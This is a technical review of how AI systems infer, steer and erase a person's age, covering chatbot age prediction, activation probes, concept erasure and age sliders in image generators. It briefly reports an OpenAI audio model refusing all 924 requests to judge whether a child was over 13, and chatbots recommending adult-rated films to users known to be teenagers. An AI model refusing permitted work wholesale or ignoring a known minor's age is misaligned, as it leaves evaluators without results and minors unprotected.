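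Two other problems would have disabled an age check without warning. A software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which still returned confident estimates averaging 37 years for children whose average age was seven. The researchers fixed the library problem and repeated those runs, so it doesn't account for the error rates above. OpenAI also retired its audio model during the study, and the replacement refused all 924 requests to say whether a child was over 13.

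A published error rate can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. The 42.5% figure is based only on usable answers, which the model gave about a third of the time. The rate would be 14.7% if a product treated every refusal as a sign of a child, and 80.1% if it treated every refusal as a sign of someone older. Retries also give children more chances to pass. In tests with background noise, Gemini judged children to be over 13 in only 6.1% of answers, but 68% of the children got past the check at least once in 27 attempts.

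### What OpenAI has deployed

ChatGPT predicts age for a whole account instead of a single conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, hours of use, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age as signals. OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer experience when it lacks confidence or information, which is the opposite of the rule in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Predictions can change, so an account may move into ChatGPT for Teens after months in the adult version.

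OpenAI doesn't mention the language model's activations in its descriptions of the system, and the signals it names don't require access to them. OpenAI or another developer could still use activations without saying so.

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rates either. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, according to which the system classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. The same summary puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so some 12 million of them would be misclassified. Without the rate at which the system classes adults as minors, nobody outside the company can work out what share of flagged users are minors. OpenAI has begun to publish under-18 evaluations with its models, but these measure how a model answers sensitive requests, not whether the system correctly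 identifies teenagers.

When the teen service launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who have given a false age. Their organisation then tested this for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, about topics such as middle-school homework, summer camps and needing a lift from a parent. They also stated outright that they were 13. No account moved to the teen service, although some of ChatGPT's replies correctly gave the user's age as 13.

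Seven days is a short history for a system that relies on patterns over time, and a few test accounts aren't enough to estimate an error rate. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, but the specific complaint was about the timing of parental controls. The article also notes that OpenAI funds Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation.

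The result is still hard to excuse, because the age was available in the conversation and the chatbot used it. A probe on the model's activations would probably have detected the age, but so would a much simpler program that searched the text for a stated age. Cases like this one lacked a connection between the conversation and the account's status.

### The privacy objection

Estimating age means profiling every user, including those who chose not to reveal their age. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a sensitive attribute from indirect language risks privacy loss and misuse. They advise against using the output alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and want human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults whom ChatGPT had wrongly tagged as teenagers objected that getting the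 restrictions lifted would invade their privacy.

The case for estimation is that a service can't treat minors differently without knowing which users are minors, and checking everyone's documents would be more intrusive. In the example of a million users, 95,000 adults would have to prove their age after being wrongly flagged as minors, compared with 950,000 under a universal check. Persona, the outside firm that checks selfies and identity documents for OpenAI, deletes them within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction.

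This addresses the worry about stored documents better than the worry about profiling. Users can email an objection to OpenAI, but the direct way to stop the predictions is to verify their age with Persona, using a selfie or an identity document. Zhang and colleagues' program limits profiling by estimating age only when a request concerns the speaker's age, school stage or a risk related to minors. A company that wants to protect every teenager by default can't easily wait for such a request. An activation probe would need no data beyond the conversation, but it could make profiling cheaper and harder for users to notice.

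### Acting on a known age

An accurate age check protects minors only if the model uses the result. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) told six models that the user was a teenager, so they did not have to work out the user's age. It then compared 75 ordinary requests for film and television recommendations with 43 requests that contained obvious warning signs, such as a reference to alcohol. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the six models, judged whether each answer, including its own, suited someone aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged Qwen's answers to film requests, and the three judges agreed 85% of the time.

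| Model | Unsuitable answers, no warning signs | Unsuitable answers, warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-12B | 85.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 18.6% |

All six models did worse on the harmless-looking requests, though for Gemini the difference could be chance. The unsuitable answers to these requests usually recommended a film or series with an adult rating, which is much less harmful than bad advice about drugs. One adult title was also enough to fail a whole list. Still, the models had the relevant fact and often didn't apply it. Gemini introduced one list as series that many teenagers enjoy, then included several that it described as mature.

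The two sets of requests differ in both subject and vocabulary, so Misra and colleagues also changed a single word in the film requests to one that signals adult content. For four of the models, unsuitable answers fell by between 11 and 57 percentage points, depending on the model and the word. In the two models whose refusals the researchers examined, the drop came largely from more frequent refusals. Claude's changes were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's rate of unsuitable answers rose from 33% to more than 90%, perhaps because it treated the word as a description of what the user wanted.

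To see where in the network the word takes effect, the researchers copied its activations from one version of a request into the other, one layer at a time. In both models they tested, Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B, the swap changed the answers only in the early layers. They took this as a sign that the models' cautious answers depend partly on whether certain words are present. But a network passes information from each word to later positions, so a swap at the word's own position would lose its effect in deeper layers even if the model later combined the request with the user's age. The experiment also left the statement of age unchanged. Measuring its contribution would require changing the age information while keeping the request the same.

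## Changing or removing the age signal in a language model

A probe can find information about a user's age in a model's activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. The same technique could serve as a safeguard, for example by making a chatbot treat a user of uncertain age as a teenager.

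### Steering towards an age group

Steering, as in the example of the pupil, follows this formula:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect ends as soon as the program stops adding the vector.

There are two common ways to get the direction v. One is to train a probe to estimate age and use its weights, since moving an activation along them raises the estimate fastest. The other is to subtract one group's mean activation from another's, for example the mean for teenagers from the mean for adults.

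Chen and colleagues used probe weights to change the age signal in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on age, such as requests for advice about books, hobbies or money, and had the model answer each one twice. In one run they pushed the activations at ten layers towards the adolescent group, and in the other towards older adults.

The answers changed in tone and content. For fun outdoor activities, the model suggested camping, kayaking and rock climbing to the supposed adolescent, in casual language with emoji. It suggested leisurely walks, picnics, birdwatching and croquet to the supposed older adult. For healthy meals, the adolescent's answer included smoothie bowls, while the older adult's answer opened with "Good day!" and mentioned heart disease, diabetes and bone health.

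GPT-4 then compared each pair of answers, in random order, and chose the one that better suited a named age group. It chose correctly for all 30 questions when the vectors came from the control probes and for 27 when they came from the reading probes, compared with about 15 expected from guessing.

The vectors clearly affect how the model addresses its user. But the test compared adolescents only with people over 64, which leaves out the ages just above 18. Several of the questions also hint at old age, such as those about retirement or staying independent. And GPT-4 judged only which group an answer suited, so the experiment doesn't test whether steering made the answers safer for adolescents.

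### Why the more accurate probe steered worse

The reading probe classified age slightly better than the control probe but was worse at steering the model. The steering difference for age was three questions in 30, which could be chance, but the control probes did better on all four attributes, succeeding on 117 of 120 questions compared with 105 for the reading probes.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The control probes were trained on many different requests, while the reading probes were trained only on the unusual task of naming the user's age. They also plotted the activations and found that the reading probe's vector pushed them outside the range the model normally produces, while the control probe's vector kept them inside it.

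The best direction for classifying can differ from the best direction for steering even in a very simple case. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, that usually rise and fall together (covariance 0.8). Adults average one unit more than teenagers on the first number and the same as teenagers on the second. The difference between the group means is then Δ = (1, 0), but if both groups have the same pattern of variation, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to:

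Σ⁻¹Δ ∝ (1, −0.8)

Σ is the table of variances and covariances. The classifier subtracts part of the second number to cancel shared variation unrelated to age, which makes it more accurate. As a steering vector, however, (1, −0.8) raises the first number while lowering the second, a combination that rarely occurs in real activations. Steering along Δ changes only the number that differs between the groups.

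This example means that a developer shouldn't choose a steering vector by its accuracy as a probe. It can't explain the gap between the two kinds of probe in the experiment, though, because both were classifiers.

### Leakage into other attributes

Holmov and colleagues compressed a model's information about its user into 128 numbers, then tested whether they could change that information and write it back into the model. They took the difference between two group means in the compressed version, such as those for low and high income, and used a learned map to turn it into a full-sized steering vector. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the difference between group means in the full activations, and with a random vector of the same length.

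The researchers measured success by asking the model multiple-choice questions about its user and counting how many answers changed to the intended value. They averaged the results over 86 value changes across their 13 attributes, which do not include age.

| Model | Learned user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
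| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The learned vector did best on all three models, by a very large margin on Llama. But a random vector flipped more than a quarter of Qwen's answers, so a flipped answer by itself is weak evidence that a vector carries the intended meaning.

On Llama, the learned vector also changed 37% of the answers about attributes it was not meant to change. There were 12 such attributes, so the answers for four or five of them changed each time, on average.

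Some of this leakage may be reasonable. A 14-year-old user is unlikely to have a degree, and a model may have learned that connection between age and education. Chen and colleagues note that their steering assumed that the model represents user attributes independently, which is unlikely to hold for age, education and income.

Leakage is still a problem when steering is used as a safeguard. A developer who steers a chatbot towards a teenage user may also shift its estimates of the user's education or mood. When Chen and colleagues steered towards a user with little schooling, the model explained DNA as a special book of instructions and added animal emoji. That answer would serve a 16-year-old studying for a biology exam poorly. The opposite case is more dangerous, because an adjustment meant for education could raise the age estimate to adult and weaken protections for a minor. Holmov and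 colleagues found that inferences about the user can also affect which requests a model refuses.

A developer would therefore need to check every attribute that affects the answers, not just the one being steered, in ordinary replies as well as questionnaires. A study of emotional states suggests why questionnaires may not be enough. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for states such as happiness and interest in eight models, then asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9. Asking the question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. If questions about the user have a similar effect, flipped multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what steering does in a normal conversation.

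### How much steering varies

A steering method that works on one model may fail on another. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, the learned vector changed the user's inferred continent in 75% of cases on Llama but only 18% on Qwen. When Martorell and Bianchi steered along their emotion probes, the ratings shifted in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and emotion. On the two small Llama models where they also tried 20 random directions, only half of the probe vectors had a larger effect than every random one.

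Yan, Wu and Le (2026) provide evidence on age itself in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote matched conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at belonging to a demographic group, for example by mentioning playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They used 50 pairs for each group and tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

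Hints that the user was a child changed the recommendations of all five models. The change was larger in conversations where the hints had moved the activations further, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.71 across models. For hints that the user was an adolescent, the correlation was 0.19 on Llama-3-8B, 0.07 on Phi-4 and 0.03 on Qwen3-14B. On three of the models, these hints almost never changed the number of recommended films that GPT-4o classed as typical of adolescents.

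The signal was clear for children but faint for teenagers, the age group closest to the legal cutoff. This may be because these models recommend much the same popular films to teenagers as to everyone else, which would leave little change to detect. That would be consistent with Misra and colleagues, who found that models often recommend films with adult ratings even when told that the user is a teenager.

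The effect of a hint also depends on the conversation around it. When users gave hints about two attributes at once, Yan and colleagues could reconstruct much of the change in the activation from the changes each kind of hint caused on its own in the same scenario. The average fit was 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. Using changes from a different scenario reduced it to about 0.1. A steering vector is an average over many conversations, so it captures only what they have in common and misses most of the change a hint causes in any one of them.

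This agrees with *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which found that steering is more reliable for properties whose example pairs all point in similar directions. Age may do badly by that standard, since mentions of homework and of a grandchild are very different kinds of evidence of age.

### Deleting a direction

To delete a direction, a program subtracts each activation's own projection along it:

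h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here v has length 1. With α = 1, the projection becomes zero, as it did for the teacher and the pupil. With a larger α, the projection changes sign, and at α = 5 it is four times its original size.

Yan and colleagues used this formula with strengths up to 5 on three models, in conversations with hints about two attributes. They tried to remove one attribute's influence without affecting the other. Stereotyped content for the targeted attribute fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only 3 of those 7. The best result was on Mistral-7B, where removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-typed films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-typed films almost unchanged.

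Removing the age direction worked much less well. On Mistral, in conversations that also hinted at gender, age-typed films fell by 2.4 points but gender-typed films rose by 2.7 points. In conversations that also hinted at race, the removal had no significant effect. On Llama, age-typed films did not fall at all, while race-typed or gender-typed films fell by 2.6 to 2.8 points, so that model's "age" vector mostly affected something other than age.

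Deleting a direction did little harm to the models' general abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5. On Mistral and Qwen, deletion also usually changed the recommendations more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. That instruction sometimes made Mistral's answers more stereotyped. But Yan and colleagues judged the deletion only by the recommended films. They did not check whether a new probe could still find age in the activations, which concept erasure is meant to prevent.

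### From adversaries to exact formulas

In an early attempt to hide age from a text classifier, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets while a second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the internal representation. The training penalised the main network whenever the adversary predicted correctly. By the end, the adversary did no better than chance, so the method appeared to have worked.

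The researchers then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, which recovered age, race and gender well above chance. The main network had learned to make the original classifier fail without removing the information. Their warning against relying on adversarial training led later researchers to methods with a mathematical guarantee.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one such method. It trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the probe's direction from every activation, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe can detect the concept. For the teacher and the pupil, a second round would delete the only direction left in their activations.

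The damage from repeated deletions adds up even in real activations, which often have thousands of numbers. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per activation. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

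Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needs no repeated rounds and removed only 17 dimensions in the same test. It relies on a proof that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept if and only if every group has the same mean activation. LEACE therefore makes the means equal, with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean. If all groups share a mean, they also share an average score, so the averages can't be used to tell which group an activation came from. Scores still vary within each group, but for the usual measures of error, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, that variation can only make the predictions worse. The classifier therefore does best by giving every activation the same prediction.

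The formula is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to:

r(x) = x − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ]

The numerator uses Σ⁻¹Δ, the weights of the best linear classifier in the earlier example. LEACE thus measures age with these weights but moves the activation along the difference between the group means.

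In an example with the same two correlated numbers, the overall mean is (0, 0) and an activation is (3, 2). The classifier's score is 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, and LEACE subtracts 1.4 from the first number to give (1.6, 2). The new first number is exactly the value predicted from the second, so it gives a linear classifier no further information about age. Setting the first number to zero would give (0, 2), a change more than twice as large.

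LEACE also works for a continuous quantity such as age in years, so a developer wouldn't need to choose a boundary such as 13, 16 or 18 before using it. After erasure, no linear formula can predict age with a smaller squared error than always guessing the average age.

Even for linear readers, the guarantee holds fully for the data used to fit the eraser but only approximately for new conversations. Erasure also doesn't ensure equal treatment. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession shrank from 0.20 to 0.08. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased data, the gap grew back to 0.16.

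A language model can also recompute an erased concept in later layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the altered activations on, and repeats this at each later layer. When they scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA-7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random directions had no visible effect, so the model clearly relied on that information. Parts of speech affect every sentence, though, while age is a narrower concept, and the researchers called for tests on narrower concepts.

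### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two age groups can have the same mean activation and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, after erasure, teenagers' activations lie at −1 and +1 along some line, half at each point, and adults' activations lie at −3 and +3, also half at each point. Adults might well be more spread out because they span a wider range of ages. Both groups have a mean of 0, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero and gives every user a probability of one half.

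If a classifier first squares the position, it gets 1 for every teenager and 9 for every adult, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. Language models are also nonlinear, so they could use such a pattern in the same way.

Even a linear threshold partly works here. Classing everyone above 2 as an adult correctly classifies all the teenagers and half of the adults, or 75% of users if the groups are equally large. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers the error a classifier minimises during training, not the share of users it classifies correctly. If a retrained logistic probe falls to chance, that mostly confirms that LEACE was computed correctly.

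Researchers have tried to close this gap with nonlinear erasure. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier methods protected against the family of nonlinear classifiers defined by one kernel, but that this protection did not transfer well to other kernels. Obliviator, a more recent method, gradually reshapes the activations to remove nonlinear dependence on the concept while preserving information that other tasks need. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the concept could be effectively encrypted in the activations.

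Age is also hard to erase because it is correlated with what people ask about. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a task and a hidden attribute are correlated, linear erasure can't hide the attribute both overall and within each category of the task without also destroying the linear signal for the task.

Suppose 80% of minors' conversations and 20% of adults' are about homework, and the model's topic score is 1 for homework and 0 for everything else. The average score is then 0.8 for minors and 0.2 for adults. LEACE must make these averages equal, which it could do by lowering every minor's score by 0.6. But homework conversations, which scored 1 for both groups before the erasure, now score 1 for adults and 0.4 for minors, so anyone who knows the topic can tell the age group from the score.

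Better nonlinear erasure can't avoid this conflict. He and colleagues prove a matching result for perfect erasure, which leaves no trace of the attribute in the activations as a whole. If those activations still contain information about a correlated task, they must reveal the attribute to someone who knows the task's answer.

They tested the linear case on images instead of conversations. In one experiment, they used chest X-rays prepared for diagnosing a collapsed lung and tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, a classifier that saw only the altered data detected tubes less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the data would have passed a standard audit. However, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

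He and colleagues' alternative equalises the group means separately within each category of the task. It regained most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and leaked little or no more information about the attribute within each diagnosis than LEACE did. However, the attribute stays visible through its ordinary connection with the task. In a chatbot, a question about homework would still hint at a young user, but the method would remove whatever else the activations reveal about age among people who ask about homework.

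### Assuming a teenager or hiding age

A developer who isn't sure of a user's age could have the model assume the user is a teenager. Without such a default, the model is unlikely to be cautious. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on the same questions with no sign of the user's age, with an indirect hint, and with a statement that the user was a child aged 7 to 11. The models often needed clear information about the child's age before they gave suitable answers.

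The simplest default is a written instruction, but a model may not follow it consistently. In *LUCid* (2026), Okite, Misra and colleagues found that when Gemini had information that the user was a teenager, it helped with some requests about alcohol and refused others. More precise wording may not solve this. Misra and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B that the user was 13, 14, 15 or 16, or in the second year of high school, and the model did worse each time on harmless-looking requests than on those with warning signs.

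Steering could make the model follow the default more reliably, but there is little evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues' adolescent vector led the model to answer more casually and suggest livelier hobbies, but nobody has shown that it also keeps adult films off a list. A developer who wants that result would do better to check the list against age ratings. Steering the model for every user whose age is uncertain would also expose many adults to any leakage.

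Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays the model's estimates about users and lets them correct those estimates. In a study with 19 adults, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns, and participants valued being able to fix the wrong ones. The same control would let a 15-year-old set their age to adult. A service could let anyone lower their displayed age but ask for evidence when someone wants to raise it.

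Hiding age is useful for decisions that shouldn't depend on it, such as screening job applicants or grading an essay. Karvonen and Marks (2025, cited by Yan and colleagues) found that neutralising the directions for demographic attributes reduced bias in hiring decisions better than instructions did. This probably wouldn't work as well for age, because the age direction did poorly in the film experiment. Age is also hard to separate from legitimate information in a job application, because years of experience and graduation dates reveal it. Removing dates that the decision doesn't need before the text reaches the model is the most reliable step.

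The two uses conflict when one chatbot serves everyone. Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing the age direction could remove suitable recommendations for a child along with the stereotypes, and they present their method as a diagnostic tool that is not ready for use. A general chatbot would need to keep the age signal for requests where a minor needs protection and suppress it only for specific tasks, so something outside the steering method has to decide which kind of request it is handling.

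## How image generators represent and adjust a person's age

An image generator has to give every face it draws an apparent age. Artists often want to choose that age, but rewording the prompt is a crude way to do it, because changing "a man" to "an older man" can produce a different man. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a person's apparent age gradually without changing the rest of the picture.

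### An age direction in a face generator

StyleGAN2 is the simplest generator in which to look for a representation of age. It predates most current text-to-image models and takes no text prompt. Its face version turns a list of 512 numbers, called the latent vector, into a portrait, and similar vectors produce similar portraits.

Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, looked for an age direction among these vectors. They took 1,336 photographs labelled with the person's age, found a latent vector that approximately reproduces each photograph, and fitted a linear regression from the vectors to the ages:

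estimated age = b + λ · w

Here w is the latent vector, λ is a list of 512 weights, and b is a constant. The formula is the same as for a probe that estimates a user's age in years. As in steering with a probe's weights, λ supplies the direction, and scaling it to length 1 gives the age direction, λ̂. To change a face, the program moves its vector along this direction and draws the result:

w′ = w + sλ̂

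A positive s makes the person older.

If λ has a length of 5, each unit of s raises the regression's age estimate by exactly five years. Two units raise the estimate for a 40-year-old woman to 50, and four raise it to 60. Her apparent age in the image may not rise as evenly, because the generator turns the vector into pixels through many nonlinear layers, and the regression describes only how vectors and ages are related on average.

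Luevano and colleagues tested the altered portraits with a separate age-estimation network and found that apparent age followed a curve, especially for people who were already old. They suggest that a face's position among the vectors may also depend on other factors, such as how old the person originally looked. Another likely reason for the curve is that a face with white hair and deep wrinkles has few signs of age left to add.

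One method fits a separate curve for each starting age group, relating step size to apparent age. To take someone from 40 to 60, the program finds both ages on that group's curve and moves by the difference in step size. The control is therefore only as accurate as the age-estimation network used to make the curve. Even before any edits, the network's estimates were lower than the faces' labeled ages, either because StyleGAN2 had smoothed the skin or because the network underestimated age.

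Changing a person's apparent age can also make them stop looking like themselves. Luevano and colleagues used two face-recognition systems to measure how far they could change apparent age while three quarters of the portraits still matched the original person. According to one system, they could make older people look many years younger but only slightly older, while they could make middle-aged people look much younger or much older. The other system allowed larger changes throughout, so the limits depend partly on the choice of recogniser.

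### Age order in image encoders

Text-to-image models contain encoders trained on very large collections of pictures, and these encoders represent age. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers. The best known, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures, so it also has a text encoder, which many diffusion models use.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested whether a single direction in an image encoder's embedding space orders faces by age. They scored the order by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship. For faces aged 21 to 60, seven encoders averaged 0.77, compared with 0.20 before training. A small nonlinear network reading the trained encoders' embeddings scored 0.78, so the single direction achieved about 98% of the network's improvement over the untrained baseline. The three CLIP encoders did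 best, at 0.81 to 0.82.

Finding the direction also took few labelled photographs. On a second collection of faces, about 1,000 of the more than 11,000 available gave 95% of the improvement over the floor.

However, putting faces in the correct order by age doesn't guarantee correct distances between them. An encoder could order people aged 30, 31 and 70 correctly and still place the first two further apart than the last two. The first test also used only faces over 20, so it doesn't show how well the order holds around 18.

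### Inside the denoiser

Many diffusion models use a U-Net as the denoiser. This network shrinks the image in stages, processes it in a narrow middle layer, and expands it again. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) calls the middle layer's activations h-space. In the face generator it describes, an image consists of 196,608 numbers, and the middle layer has 32,768 activations at each denoising step. The paper's method adds an offset to these activations during generation, much as steering does in a language model.

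Earlier work on a method called Asyrp found that a direction in h-space has the same effect on different pictures, that its effect grows in proportion to the size of the offset, and that it works across denoising steps. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) checked the first and third findings by averaging each direction over 20 samples, and then over the steps as well. The averaged directions changed a real photograph in almost the same way as the original ones. The evidence is two illustrated edits, so it doesn't show how often this works. If it holds for age, researchers don't need to find a new age direction for every denoising step.

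Single units in a denoiser often respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. To find the features for an attribute such as age or gender, they trained a small classifier to recognise the attribute and calculated how much each feature contributed to its prediction. They added up these contributions over many generated pictures, then strengthened or weakened the features with the highest totals.

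The method was intended to correct skewed output, such as a model that draws nearly everyone in one age group. It finds features that change an age classifier's prediction, which may differ from what people mean by age. If the classifier relied on glasses to recognise older people, some of the "age" features would represent glasses.

Researchers can also intervene earlier, in the encoded prompt. *FairImagen* (2025) removes the part of the encoding that varies with age and adds random noise, so that portraits of people in a given occupation show more varied ages. It uses three broad groups of adults (about 18 to 30, 31 to 55, and 56 or older) because it is hard to tell whether a generated person is 35 or 38. The text encoder may become the more useful place to intervene because many newer generators have replaced the U-Net with a transformer, which has no comparable narrow middle layer.

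### Concept Sliders and entanglement

*Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts this kind of control into an adaptor, a small file of weight changes. The method compares the denoiser's predictions for two opposite descriptions, such as an older person and a younger adult. The difference between the predictions shows how the model would make a picture look older. The adaptor learns to add this difference when the prompt mentions only a person, and the user sets the adaptor's strength with a single number.

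When Gandikota and colleagues trained an early age slider on a single pair of descriptions, it also changed the person's apparent race or gender in 36% of pictures.

Suppose a model draws a man 70% of the time for "an older person" and 50% for "a younger adult". The difference between the model's predictions for these two descriptions then contains some maleness as well as age, so an age slider built from it will make a 40-year-old woman look both older and slightly more masculine. One pair of descriptions can't separate age from gender because the two are correlated in the model's pictures.

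Editing a person's age in a generated picture can also change their race or gender. Gandikota and colleagues solved much of this problem by contrasting older and younger people of the same race, for several races, and combining the differences. Race is the same on both sides of each comparison, so it largely cancels out, and the same approach works for gender. Unwanted changes of race or gender fell to 10% of the 2,500 pictures tested, while the age effect remained about as strong. Two ways of editing age through the prompt changed race or gender in 33% and 38% of pictures.

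The adaptor's form also helped. It stores each change to a large table of weights as the product of two much narrower tables, which limits it to fairly simple changes. Without this restriction, the figure rose from 10% to 19%.

One picture in ten is still a high rate for a tool that should change only age. The method also protects only the attributes that someone has listed, so if the model associates old age with something unlisted, such as formal clothes or poverty, the slider will probably change that too. Gandikota and colleagues wanted an automatic way to choose what to protect.

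### Separating several attributes at once

*CompSlider* (Zhu, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) attributes entanglement to unbalanced training data. If the younger adults in the training photographs smile more than the older ones, the model learns to treat a smile as a sign of youth. Concept Sliders made this worse for users changing two attributes, because the result depended on which slider they applied first.

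CompSlider uses one network for all its sliders and trains it on random combinations of settings as well as those found in photographs. No photograph exists for most of the random combinations, so a second network checks the result by estimating from the output how far each slider moved. If moving the age slider also leaves traces of a smile, the second network makes mistakes and the training penalises both networks.

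In a test of CompSlider on 300 prompts, with sliders for age, anger, smiling, surprise and sadness, moving one slider affected another attribute in 14.0% of cases, compared with 27.2% for Concept Sliders. The test didn't include gender or race, so it doesn't show whether CompSlider keeps them fixed when age changes.

Separating the attributes made it harder for the model to keep the same person across pictures. With the check on random combinations as the only safeguard, face-recognition software found the same person in 49% of comparisons between pictures from the same prompt. Adding a rule that small slider movements should cause small changes raised this to 91%.

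CompSlider has separate sliders for grey hair and beards, which raises the question of what an age slider should leave unchanged. If the age slider must not turn hair grey, it has to age a man from 40 to 70 by changing only his skin and the shape of his face. If it can turn hair grey, then grey hair is part of age and no longer counts as entanglement. Entanglement rates and comparisons between methods depend on such choices.

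Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, moved the control into the text encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder on descriptions of faces covering 52 attributes. To age someone, the program finds the features that the word "old" activates, turns them back into an ordinary text encoding, and adds an adjustable amount of the result to the encoded prompt. The same autoencoder works for all the attributes, so none of them needs a separately trained slider.

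For "old", the new method's edits kept a similarity of 0.72 between the faces before and after, as measured by a face-recognition model, compared with 0.60 for AttributeControl and 0.43 for Concept Sliders. Adding the encoding of "old" directly, without the autoencoder, gave 0.50. Similarity scores are hard to interpret alone, because a slider that hardly changed anyone's age would score very well. A vision-language model (one that accepts both pictures and text) also rated how well the edits followed the request, kept the person's identity and looked natural. The new method averaged 4.05 out of 5, AttributeControl 4.04 and Concept Sliders 3.79. Ye and colleagues found that stronger settings damaged the results more for ageing than for smiling or make-up, and concluded that age is more closely tied to identity.

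They also reported that their slider was the most linear, with an R² of 0.973, compared with 0.966 for Concept Sliders and 0.962 for AttributeControl. An R² of 1 would mean that equal slider steps move facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, by equal numbers of pixels. Wrinkles and grey hair can make a person look 30 years older without moving any landmark, so a high score is weak evidence that equal steps add equal numbers of years. The three scores also differ by only 0.011 at most.

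### What makes a good slider

Researchers had usually judged sliders by how much closer the edited picture came to a description such as "an old person", according to CLIP. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, show that this can reward a slider that jumps abruptly from one appearance to another. They propose measuring three properties instead:

- **Range** is how far the slider can move the attribute between its two ends.
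- **Smoothness** is how evenly the change is spread over the steps.
- **Preservation** is how little the rest of the picture changes.

Suppose one slider produces faces that look 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, while another produces 30, 32, 34, 66 and 70. Both cover 40 years. The first has four equal gaps, so their standard deviation is 0. The second has gaps of 2, 2, 32 and 4 years, with a standard deviation of about 13. FreeSliders measures smoothness this way, but because it doesn't measure age in years, it uses CLIP's scores for how well each picture matches the description.

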